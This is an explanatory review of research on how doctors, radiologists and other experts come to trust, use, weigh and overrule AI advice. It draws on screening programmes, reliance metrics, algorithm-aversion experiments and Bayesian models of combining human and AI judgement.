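# How experts come to accept, work with and overrule AI systems

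## What it means for an expert to accept and use AI advice well

Doctors, judges, engineers, programmers and weather forecasters now do part of their work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The system produces a prediction, a recommendation or a draft, which the expert then follows, changes or rejects. An expert here is a trained professional who is responsible for the result and could reach it without the system. More than 80% of US physicians use AI professionally, double the share in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The figure comes from a voluntary survey of 1,692 physicians in early 2026, as The ASCO Post's *AMA survey finds rapid growth in physician AI adoption* reports, so it may overstate use somewhat. It is also little evidence of whether physicians make better decisions with AI. Acceptance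 and good results are separate aims, because an expert can ignore a good system, or accept one too readily and adopt its mistakes.

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose to read with an AI system called Vara MG. The system tags the least suspicious examinations, more than half of them all, as normal. The radiologist reads the most suspicious 1.5% without help first. If the radiologist judges one of these normal, an alert marks the suspicious region on the image,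 and the radiologist has to review the reading and accept or reject the suggestion.

People train, validate, explain, take assistance from and overrule a system of this kind. Vara's developers trained theirs on more than two million images, with labels from radiologists' reports and biopsies, and radiologists outlined findings in more than 200,000 of them. Validation means checking the output against known outcomes. The developers set the cut-offs for the tag and the alert on separate, older screening data, and the study then tested the system in daily work. Radiologists received a modest explanation, consisting of a marked region on the image and some training in what the tags and alerts mean. The tags and alerts themselves provided the assistance. The radiologists often overruled the system, rejecting 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. They also sent 8,032 examinations with a normal tag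 to the conference and found 20 cancers among them, though in some of these the suspicion may have come from a colleague reading without the AI display.

The system advises the radiologist where its score is clearly low or clearly high, and the radiologist takes over the remaining four in ten examinations, where the score doesn't support a confident label. Researchers call this handover deferral, or decision referral. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this design on past examinations. In the simulation, the radiologist received both the uncertain and the suspicious examinations with no sign of how the system had classified them, which kept the human reading independent.

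### How good the advice is: sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies. A reader with 80% sensitivity finds 80 of every 100 cancers. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening, specificity was 98.5% both with and without AI, so about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm.

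Vara's models give each examination a score from 0 to 1. Lowering the cut-off for raising the alarm catches more cancers (higher sensitivity) but also flags more healthy women (lower specificity). The developers therefore used two models. They optimised the one behind the normal tag for sensitivity, because a cancer tagged as normal may go unnoticed. They optimised the one behind the alert for specificity, because frequent false alerts would waste the radiologists' time and goodwill.

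A system is well calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability, about 70% turn out positive. Without calibration, a confidence figure is little help in choosing between two answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI agents. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers gave the right one at a rate near chance. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of today's systems.

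### Trust, adoption and reliance

Adoption is the voluntary, continued use of a system in ordinary work. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work still builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is how far the expert's final decision follows the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour.

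Lee and See use a model from social psychology to explain the gap between trusting a system and using it. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Someone may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to use. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research.

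A trust questionnaire is a weak substitute for observing people's decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants filled in a trust scale and made decisions with AI advice. Those with higher scores followed the advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people agreed with the AI.

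Adoption and trust can move in opposite directions. The share of software developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of the programming question-and-answer site's annual survey. Trust in AI fell between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and experienced developers typically showed the most distrust, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). The 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). In that survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, so about half of the daily users did not report trusting it. Familiarity may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more, and this kind of survey cannot separate the two explanations.

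The German radiologists could choose whether to use the AI display for each examination, and some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience. For part of the study, the AI display could not enlarge all four images at once, and annotations did not carry over well between programs when radiologists met in conference. A radiologist who avoided the AI on the harder cases may therefore not have objected to its advice.

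Experts can also trust a system for one function and not another. In the quiz tournament, teams could "mute" an AI teammate so that it no longer answered on their behalf, but they still saw its suggestions in a later round where the humans made the final decision. An expert may sensibly refuse to let a system act unseen and still welcome its advice.

### Misuse and disuse

The problem is older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley wrote about automation in general and separated misuse from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to make biased decisions or fail to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a task without regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

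Lee and See give cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit. Lee and See connect the first failure to overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and the second to distrust, where trust falls short of it. (They call the match between trust and capability "calibration", a word that also refers to the agreement between probabilities and outcomes.) Trust also has to vary across the parts of a system, because some are more dependable than others. A radiologist who trusted Vara's normal tags and its alerts equally would be wrong about at least one of them.

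False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often overlook how the rarity of a condition contributes to the problem. The German programme found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. At a specificity of 98.5%, roughly 15 of the other 994 would get a false alarm, so false alarms would outnumber cancers by more than two to one even though the test is rarely wrong about a healthy woman. An expert who finds that most alarms are false may start to dismiss all of them.

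Misuse and disuse describe how a person generally uses a machine, while newer research looks at individual decisions. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect.

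### Measuring appropriate reliance

The measures are easier to follow with an invented example in which an expert and an AI system each judge the same 100 cases. Both are right in 70, only the expert in 10, only the AI in 15, and neither in 5. The expert alone therefore scores 80 and the AI alone 85. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 95. After forming her own answers, the expert sees the AI's. She switches to the AI's answer in 9 of the 15 cases where only the AI was right, and in 4 of the 10 where only she was right.

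| Who is right at first | Cases | What the expert does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | Keeps the shared answer | 70 |
| Only the expert | 10 | Gives up her right answer in 4 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 15 | Accepts the correction in 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 5 | Keeps the wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 85 |

Her score rises from 80 to 85. The advice has helped her, but she does no better than the AI would have done alone. To achieve complementarity, where the assisted expert beats both the expert alone and the AI alone, she would have needed to make one more helpful change or one fewer harmful one.

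The expert's score depends on how she handles the 25 cases in which she and the AI disagree. She switched to the AI's answer in 13 of them, but we can learn almost nothing about the quality of her decisions from that number alone. She would have scored 93 if all 13 switches had been useful, but 73 if she had accepted all 10 harmful corrections and only 3 useful ones. If she accepts a share *p* of the AI's corrections regardless of merit, her expected score is 80 + 5*p*, which reaches the AI's 85 only when she accepts them all. She therefore has to tell good advice from bad to score higher than the AI.

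Two measures capture that ability. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set them out as follows:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that the expert accepts: 9 / (9 + 6) = 0.6.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of harmful corrections that she rejects: 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6.

Her final score is then 70 + 15 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. An expert who picks the right answer whenever either she or the AI has it scores 1 on both measures. An expert who accepts all of the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

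Many studies use a simpler method, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores what the person thought beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this method, which they call the traditional view. By this method, the expert in the example overrelies in 9 of the 15 cases where the AI is wrong, including the 5 where she had made the same mistake herself and the advice changed nothing. In a yes-or-no decision, agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice is the same as being right, so the overall score is just accuracy. Ten other experiments used the approach behind RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The last two measured whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, an approach that also counts cases where both start out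 wrong. The quiz teams of Gor and colleagues reached the correct answer in 5.5% of such cases, so the perfect chooser's 95 is not a strict limit when people can think again.

Whether a design appears to work can depend on the measure used. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance (RAIR) compared with explanations that listed the important features, but lowered relative self-reliance (RSR) compared with no explanation. If the study had reported only RAIR, the examples would have looked like a success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and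 showed no sign of getting better at telling right from wrong advice. When an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people agree with it more will tend to raise such a score.

These measures have a serious limitation for the study of experts, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven experiments also used a simulated AI. The quiz tournament is unusual in having skilled players. They leaned slightly towards underreliance, missing 3.9% of the chances to take up a correct suggestion, while the AI misled them in 1.7%.

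The formulas need the expert's first opinion and the true answer, which are also seldom available in ordinary work. The German programme recorded the first opinion, because the alert appeared only after the radiologist had called an examination normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody knew at publication how many of those were missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expected an answer only after two to three years of follow-up.

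## Why experts take up a system or refuse it

A radiologist can accept or reject an AI system's alerts only after her hospital has bought the system and she has decided to consult it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the individual's decision to consult such tools in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* They interviewed 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners, and the team looked for candidates partly among people who had published articles about AI. The sample therefore probably includes few experts with no interest in AI.

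Experts who adopt a system usually encounter it, try it on familiar cases, hear what colleagues think of it, and then begin to use it routinely. They can drop out at any point. The steps overlap in practice, and most studies cover only one of them.

### First contact

Before experts have seen a system work, they judge it by the task it would take on and by what they already believe about such systems. Yu and colleagues sort the considerations into four groups: the expert's own background, the expert's view of the system, the consequences for the expert, and the effects on other people, such as patients or the employer. Acceptance of the same kind of tool can vary by profession. Journalists, lawyers and public officials often use AI to gather and sort large collections of documents, while doctors do so less. Journalists, public officials and doctors use it to tailor their communications, but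 lawyers avoid doing so.

Some objections have little to do with accuracy. One interviewee from medicine believed that the best clinicians fit their decisions to the patient, whatever the statistics favour. Another, from the public sector, used AI for brainstorming but believed in doing all the writing personally. Other objections concern status. In October 2026 the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to public claims that AI is better informed than doctors, arguing that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Most US physicians already use AI, so the dispute is about what role it should have.

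In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 88% of physicians called validation of safety and efficacy important for adoption, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Nine of the 14 tied their trust to evidence and clinical usefulness. Evidence from other kinds of hospital may not be enough. One doctor would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic records.

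### Trying the system and seeing it err

An expert who gets past these doubts will often try the system on cases whose answers she knows. Every system makes mistakes, so she will eventually see one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond to such mistakes in five experiments with 2,367 participants, mostly students and online workers. They called the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

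In the first experiment, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers split participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose to be paid for either their own forecasts or the model's on all ten of the next applicants, earning one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

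The model was the better bet for every group. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes in this task, against 0.16 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model at work were less likely to bet on it. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, followed the same pattern:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
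| Neither set of results | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both sets of results | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it by about half a point, but seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% had watched the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been chance in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Participants who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly bet on the human.

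The business-school model forecast poorly in absolute terms. Betting on it would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so its forecasts were within five percentiles less than a fifth of the time. In an easier task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as the participants. Participants were still averse to the model, but the effect looks weaker. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between having watched both forecasters and betting on the human in the first experiment, and 0.12 to 0.15 in the two airline experiments. The participants and the payments also differed, so the model's accuracy may not explain the whole gap. An expert who tries a strong system today sees fewer errors than participants in the first experiment did, and may be less put off.

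### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. Lay people estimated a quantity from a picture, or forecast the popularity of songs, and then received advice. They shifted their answers further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them the algorithm's past errors. In the business-school experiment, the participants who had not seen the model's errors also trusted it more than themselves. Seeing an algorithm make errors therefore explains much of the difference between aversion and appreciation.

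People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that participants bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, though this compares two separate experiments. They suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. Confidence in their own skill also makes people less likely to choose the model. When the researchers made success easier by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result, participants grew more confident in themselves and chose the model less, while their opinion of the model stayed about the same.

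The studies also gave participants different choices. Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's had to use the model for all ten forecasts or none. In later experiments, people used a model more when they could modify its output.

Expertise also tends to make people averse to algorithmic advice. In the last of Logg's experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, found that knowledge of a field reduced people's use of algorithmic forecasts and worsened their results. The medical reference service epocrates reports that aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise.

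An expert at work has usually seen the system make mistakes, compares it with her own judgement and feels confident in that judgement. All three make her more averse to using it. But she can normally take part of its advice and leave the rest, which makes her less averse.

### Disagreement with the expert's own judgement

Recent medical studies show a similar effect of expertise. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees diagnosed ear images and could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Professors rejected the recommendation in 34% of these disagreements, senior residents in 16% and junior residents in 20%. Seniority alone does not predict refusal, since junior residents refused slightly more often than senior ones.

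When professors rejected the AI's advice, they reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all groups, clinicians were right in 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected the advice and in 96% of the cases where they accepted it. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases where clinicians rejected its advice and got the diagnosis wrong. With a less accurate system, the professors' caution would have looked wiser.

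The same doctor may also treat advice differently inside and outside her own field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote a plan for each case and then saw AI recommendations. They left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but in only 7.5% of specialist cases. In the specialist cases, their adherence to recommended practice doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Only nine physicians took part, so the percentages are rough. The physicians accepted more help in the cases they knew less about, which is sensible if the system is reliable there, but those are also the cases where they are least able to notice its errors.

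*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital used AI tools in their ordinary work to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools often contradicted the radiologists' first judgements without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Radiologists in two of the departments did not use the AI results in their final decisions. Those in the third consistently did, because they had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they already knew. Such questioning takes effort, and a busy radiologist who cannot tell why a tool disagrees can easily ignore it instead.

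Experts trust a system more easily when it agrees with them. Twelve of the 14 intensive-care clinicians in Rahman's interviews linked trust to how well a system matched their own thinking. But a system can correct an expert only when it disagrees with her, so the cases where it could improve her decisions are also the ones that strain her trust most.

### What colleagues think

An expert who finds a system useful may still worry about how using it looks to others. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed each of 276 practising clinicians one of three descriptions of a physician. The physician either used no generative AI (AI that writes text), used it as the main tool for making decisions, or used it only to verify a decision. The clinicians rated the physician who used AI as the main tool as less clinically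 skilled than the one who used none. Using it only for verification reduced this penalty but did not remove it. The physician was imaginary, and people may be kinder to a colleague whose work they know.

Law has a similar problem. One interviewee told Yu and colleagues that it was "a little shameful" for lawyers to use ChatGPT for legal work, given the publicity about misuse. An interviewee from the public sector pointed out that human mistakes have familiar justifications, such as a lack of diligence, while an algorithm's mistakes are harder to explain. This may be partly why people forgive algorithms less.

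A human adviser also shares responsibility for a decision. The opinion article *In AI we trust?*, on consultation in medicine, argues that AI cannot take legal or moral responsibility for its recommendations. A physician who follows a chatbot instead of a specialist therefore has no colleague who answers for the advice.

Respected colleagues can also encourage adoption. Two of Rahman's interviewees mentioned the influence of opinion leaders, and one senior doctor wanted clinicians with expertise in deteriorating patients to endorse an algorithm that predicts deterioration. Such an endorsement gives users a judgement of quality that most have no time to make themselves, but its reliability depends on how well the endorser has tested the system.

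### Routine use or abandonment

Many experts try a system and then use it for only a small part of their work. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* followed a network of emergency departments that had an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the medical note. Between May 2024 and June 2025, 166 of the 329 active clinicians used the scribe, but it produced fewer than one in ten notes. About a quarter of the 17,780 recordings that clinicians started never led to a signed AI note. If some clinicians lacked access for part of the period, these figures understate how much the willing ones used the scribe.

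A survey of whether people use AI would count all 166 as users. The high rates of use that physicians report call for the same caution, because most current use, according to the American Medical Association, is in documentation and summarising, where a physician can check the output against what she has just heard or read. A doctor who lets AI draft her notes does not necessarily accept its opinion on a diagnosis.

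Clinicians who routinely use an advisory system can come to trust it without much understanding of how it works. Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed hospital staff who worked with a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The staff had come to trust the system through experience with it, expert endorsement and evidence that it had passed validation. They had no deep knowledge of machine learning, and saw themselves as working in partnership with the system while making the decisions themselves. Interviews with users tend to miss people who gave up on the system, so they are better evidence of how trust develops than of how common it is.

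The intensive-care clinicians expected much the same of themselves. Eleven of the 14 told Rahman that repeated exposure and consistently accurate predictions would build their trust, and six valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. They expected explanations to matter most at the start, for junior staff and in complicated cases. These were mostly guesses, because none of the decision-support tools they had used ran on AI and three of the 14 still worked with paper charts. They also warned that too many false alarms would erode their trust, which can lead clinicians to abandon a system they use routinely.

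Interviewees in all four professional fields that Yu and colleagues studied said attitudes became warmer after exposure to AI, especially where the employer supported the tool. One described doctors who were uninterested at first but began to try a secure language model when their hospital made it available to everyone.

These accounts seem to contradict *Algorithm Aversion*, where exposure reduced trust. The kind of exposure may explain the difference. The business-school participants expected more of the model than of themselves, then saw 15 results in a row, most of them far off. Hospital staff encounter a system over months, can consult colleagues, and are free to ignore it.

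### Whether aversion still describes experts

One way to test for prejudice against AI is to keep the advice the same and change only the label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two studies that did this with 2,280 lay people. Participants rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that an AI had written it, alone or with a physician, than when they believed that it came from a physician alone.

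The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, the senior doctors who also teach. They rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human. This is good evidence that such doctors do not discount advice merely because a machine gave it, but they could still be equally willing to follow bad advice from either source.

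Doctors who accept AI advice on its merits can still have reservations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 acute-care clinicians. Only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights, while 79% said that understanding how an AI reaches its output increases their trust. One nurse trusted AI "only 50%" and still went through the reasoning personally in each case. In the American Medical Association's survey, more than three-quarters of physicians saw an advantage for patient care in AI, up from 65% in 2023, but 40% were as concerned as they were excited about it.

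Physicians in 2026 therefore do not generally refuse AI advice. They now resist it more selectively, most of all when it contradicts their judgement in a field they know well. The faculty study does not settle whether they have also become more forgiving of an algorithm's errors, because doctors can learn the source of advice from a label but not how often that source has been wrong. There is less evidence from outside medicine, and the lawyers' embarrassment about ChatGPT suggests that professions are accepting AI at different speeds.

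## How experts combine their own judgement with AI predictions

A doctor who is willing to take an AI's advice still has to decide how much it should change her mind in each case. According to probability theory, an ideal expert would start from how common the disease is, then adjust for what she sees in the patient and for the AI's prediction, giving more weight to stronger evidence. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating.

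An expert who knows how reliable an AI is, and how far its evidence overlaps with her own, cannot do worse on average by seeing its predictions. She can always ignore them, so she changes a decision only when the change makes a good result more likely. The AI will still mislead her in some cases. An expert who misjudges its reliability or the overlap can do worse with the AI than without it.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

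Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far professional radiologists depart from this ideal when they read chest X-rays. Their AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which here included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area in the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. A radiologist could therefore have useful information that the AI lacked, even if the AI read images better than she did.

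The researchers had each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the clinical history, and some with both. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad groups of abnormality: cloudy areas in the lungs, and changes to the heart and the centre of the chest.

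The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by comparing the answers with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients under each set of information. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four sets, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The last 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These two smaller groups let the researchers see how the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient changed with the AI's prediction.

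The researchers measured accuracy by how well the radiologists and the AI ranked patients with an abnormality above patients without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the radiologists' own probability estimates with the AI's gave a score of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not.

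When the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement themselves, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not change significantly on average. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, but worse than without it when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the judgements of radiologists who were unsure to begin with, and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that the patient did not have the abnormality. An uncertain prediction would not make an ideal expert's judgement worse, because she would know how little weight to give it.

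Unfamiliarity with the system is an unlikely explanation. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example patients with the AI's output, learned that it used only the X-ray, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had worked with radiology AI before. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Two errors in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how experts revise their probabilities. The model uses odds because each piece of evidence then multiplies them. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. If a shadow is three times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it, seeing the shadow triples the odds to 3 in favour and 9 against, which is a probability of 25%.

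An ideal expert multiplies her own odds, after she has examined the patient, by the factor that the AI's prediction adds. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum, and two weights, *b* and *d*, allow for human error:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI factor) + *d* × log(own odds)

For the ideal expert, both weights equal 1. Her AI factor also accounts for what she has already seen. Among cases that look the same to her as this one, it compares how often the AI would give this prediction if the disease were present with how often it would do so if the disease were absent.

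Experts can depart from the ideal in two ways. In *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias, they give the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (*b* smaller than *d*). In *signal dependence neglect*, they treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same image.

Suppose a disease has prior odds of 1 to 9, and a radiologist's reading and an AI's prediction would each multiply those odds by 3 on its own. Much of the AI's evidence is a shadow that the radiologist has already counted. To avoid counting it twice, she should multiply the odds from her own reading by only 1.5, rather than 3, when she adds the AI's prediction.

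| | If she treats the AI as independent | If she allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 9 (10%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |
| After her own reading | 3 to 9 (25%) | 3 to 9 (25%) |
| After the AI's prediction | 9 to 9 (50%) | 4.5 to 9 (33%) |

The right answer is 33%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 50%. She may then order tests that the evidence does not justify.

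Ignoring the overlap can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she estimates a 50% chance of disease from her own reading, and the AI then gives 25%. That is above the 10% she would assume for any patient, so it looks like evidence for the disease, and treating it as independent of her reading would raise her estimate to 75%. But the AI has assessed the same shadow she did. If patients with such a shadow usually get a higher score from the AI, its 25% is evidence against the disease, and she should lower her estimate.

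Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, in a version of the model where radiologists ignore the overlap. The radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own judgement, and also misread what it added. With these weights, the radiologist in the table would end with an estimate of about 34%, because her two errors happen to cancel. In the other example, her estimate would rise from 50% to 57% when it should have fallen.

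To estimate the weights, the researchers had to work out how much information the AI's prediction added for someone who had already read the X-ray. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unassisted ones. They then compared three accounts of how radiologists revise their estimates after seeing the AI's prediction. The account in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own fitted clearly better than the two in which they allow for it.

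Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. An expert whose only mistake is to underweight the AI moves in the right direction but stops too soon. Whenever she changes a decision, an ideal expert would have changed it too, so she still doesn't lose from using the AI, though she gains less than she could. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own can cause losses, and these losses appear in the data where the model predicts. In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist the wrong way, and there the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, it would push her the right way without going too far, and the AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining half, where she might go the right way but overshoot, the error increased by 0.032.

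The evidence for these two errors is good but indirect. The researchers did not pre-register this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Radiologists also varied, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI. The experiment did not test whether radiologists would learn to weigh the predictions properly with long experience or feedback on past mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to do this, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

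### What 106 earlier experiments found

People other than radiologists also fail to benefit fully from a good system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone.

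A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, for legal or ethical reasons, will want to know whether the AI improves the doctor's work, and on average it did. Someone who could choose to use the AI without a doctor will want to know how the doctor and AI together compare with the better of the two working alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the human alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and pool of participants, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks:

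| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at recognising when the AI is wrong. For example, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling a system that can tell them apart.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, and neither did the type of participant.

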